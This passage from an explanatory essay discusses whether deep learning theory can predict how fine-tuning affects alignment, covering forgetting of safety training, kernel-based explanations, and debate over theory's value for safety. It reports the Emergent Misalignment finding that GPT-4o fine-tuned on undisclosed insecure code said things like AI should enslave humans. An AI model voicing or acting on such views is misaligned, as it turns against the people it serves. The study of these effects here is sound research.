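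Forgetting matters for alignment because later fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training. In principle, one can calculate forgetting from the theory, but this requires a complete description of both tasks, and the theory has been solved only for small regression problems. Developers also want to know what will happen in situations that nobody has described.

### How far alignment training carries over

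In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. About 20% of the time, the resulting model unexpectedly gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security.

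None of the solvable models of fine-tuning forecast this result. Lazy theory can accommodate it afterwards. Suppose every example has a kernel value of 1 with itself and a small value ρ with every other input, including the unrelated questions. If training teaches the network to output 1 on N examples, kernel regression gives an output of

Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

on a new question. With ρ = 0.01, this is 0.01 after one example, 0.50 after 100 and 0.98 after 6,000. A similarity too weak to notice in a single example can therefore dominate once thousands of examples share it. But if ρ is 0.00001, the output after 6,000 examples is only 0.06. The formula becomes a forecast only if researchers measure the similarities before training, and it would have to give a much smaller value for code that the user requested for a class.

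Training often fails to generalize as intended. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training on cases like those in one of their tests improved the models' behaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and nearly eliminated the model's own misbehaviour in the test's fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

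These successes did not settle the problem. Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. A useful theory would have to predict that training on insecure code changes a model's behaviour broadly, while training on good behaviour often changes it only in cases like the training examples.

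Superficial similarity predicts the effects of fine-tuning poorly, since facing a dilemma looks more like facing another dilemma than like giving advice. The kernel measures similarity using the model itself, so it might predict them better. Researchers could test this by calculating the kernel between several candidate training sets and a set of audit questions, then publishing the predicted ranking before fine-tuning. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues needed only 32 examples for their kernel, so the calculation may be feasible. The prediction could still fail if fine-tuning isn't lazy, which is more likely for long reinforcement learning runs than for a few epochs on a small dataset.

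### Is such theory useful for safety?

Simon and colleagues argue that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the variables that matter for oversight and control. They expect it to support interpretability research and want it to eventually provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work". They concede that theory so far plays little role in daily deep learning practice.

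*Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical LessWrong forum post also from April 2026, says that pessimism about such theory is widespread among academics and people who build AI systems. It also objects that learning mechanics would describe important aspects of deep learning but not all of it. The reviewer now views the work on infinite width more favourably than before, but still doubts that we will soon have a theory of which features networks learn.

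Simon and colleagues would probably accept that the theory covers only some aspects of neural networks, since they say it shouldn't try to describe everything. Its value for safety depends on which aspects it covers. Its best-known success, transferring learning rates between models, doesn't help a regulator predict how a model will behave. The case that it helps interpretability is stronger. Tests on artificial data with known features, like the data used in toy models of superposition, showed that sparse autoencoders can explain most of the variance while finding few of the true features. This limitation matters to researchers who rely on autoencoders to check a model for dangerous goals.

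A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* was impressed by the theory but saw its "sterility vis-a-vis frontier LLMs" as a sign that researchers are looking in the wrong place, and called for theories that focus more on data. The evidence partly supports this. The theories that predicted how language models arrange months and categories started from word counts, whereas µP, which ignores what the data contain, predicts only how to scale training. To apply a data-based theory to alignment, researchers would have to work out which kinds of behaviour occur together in a model's training text, and so which ones fine-tuning is likely to change together.
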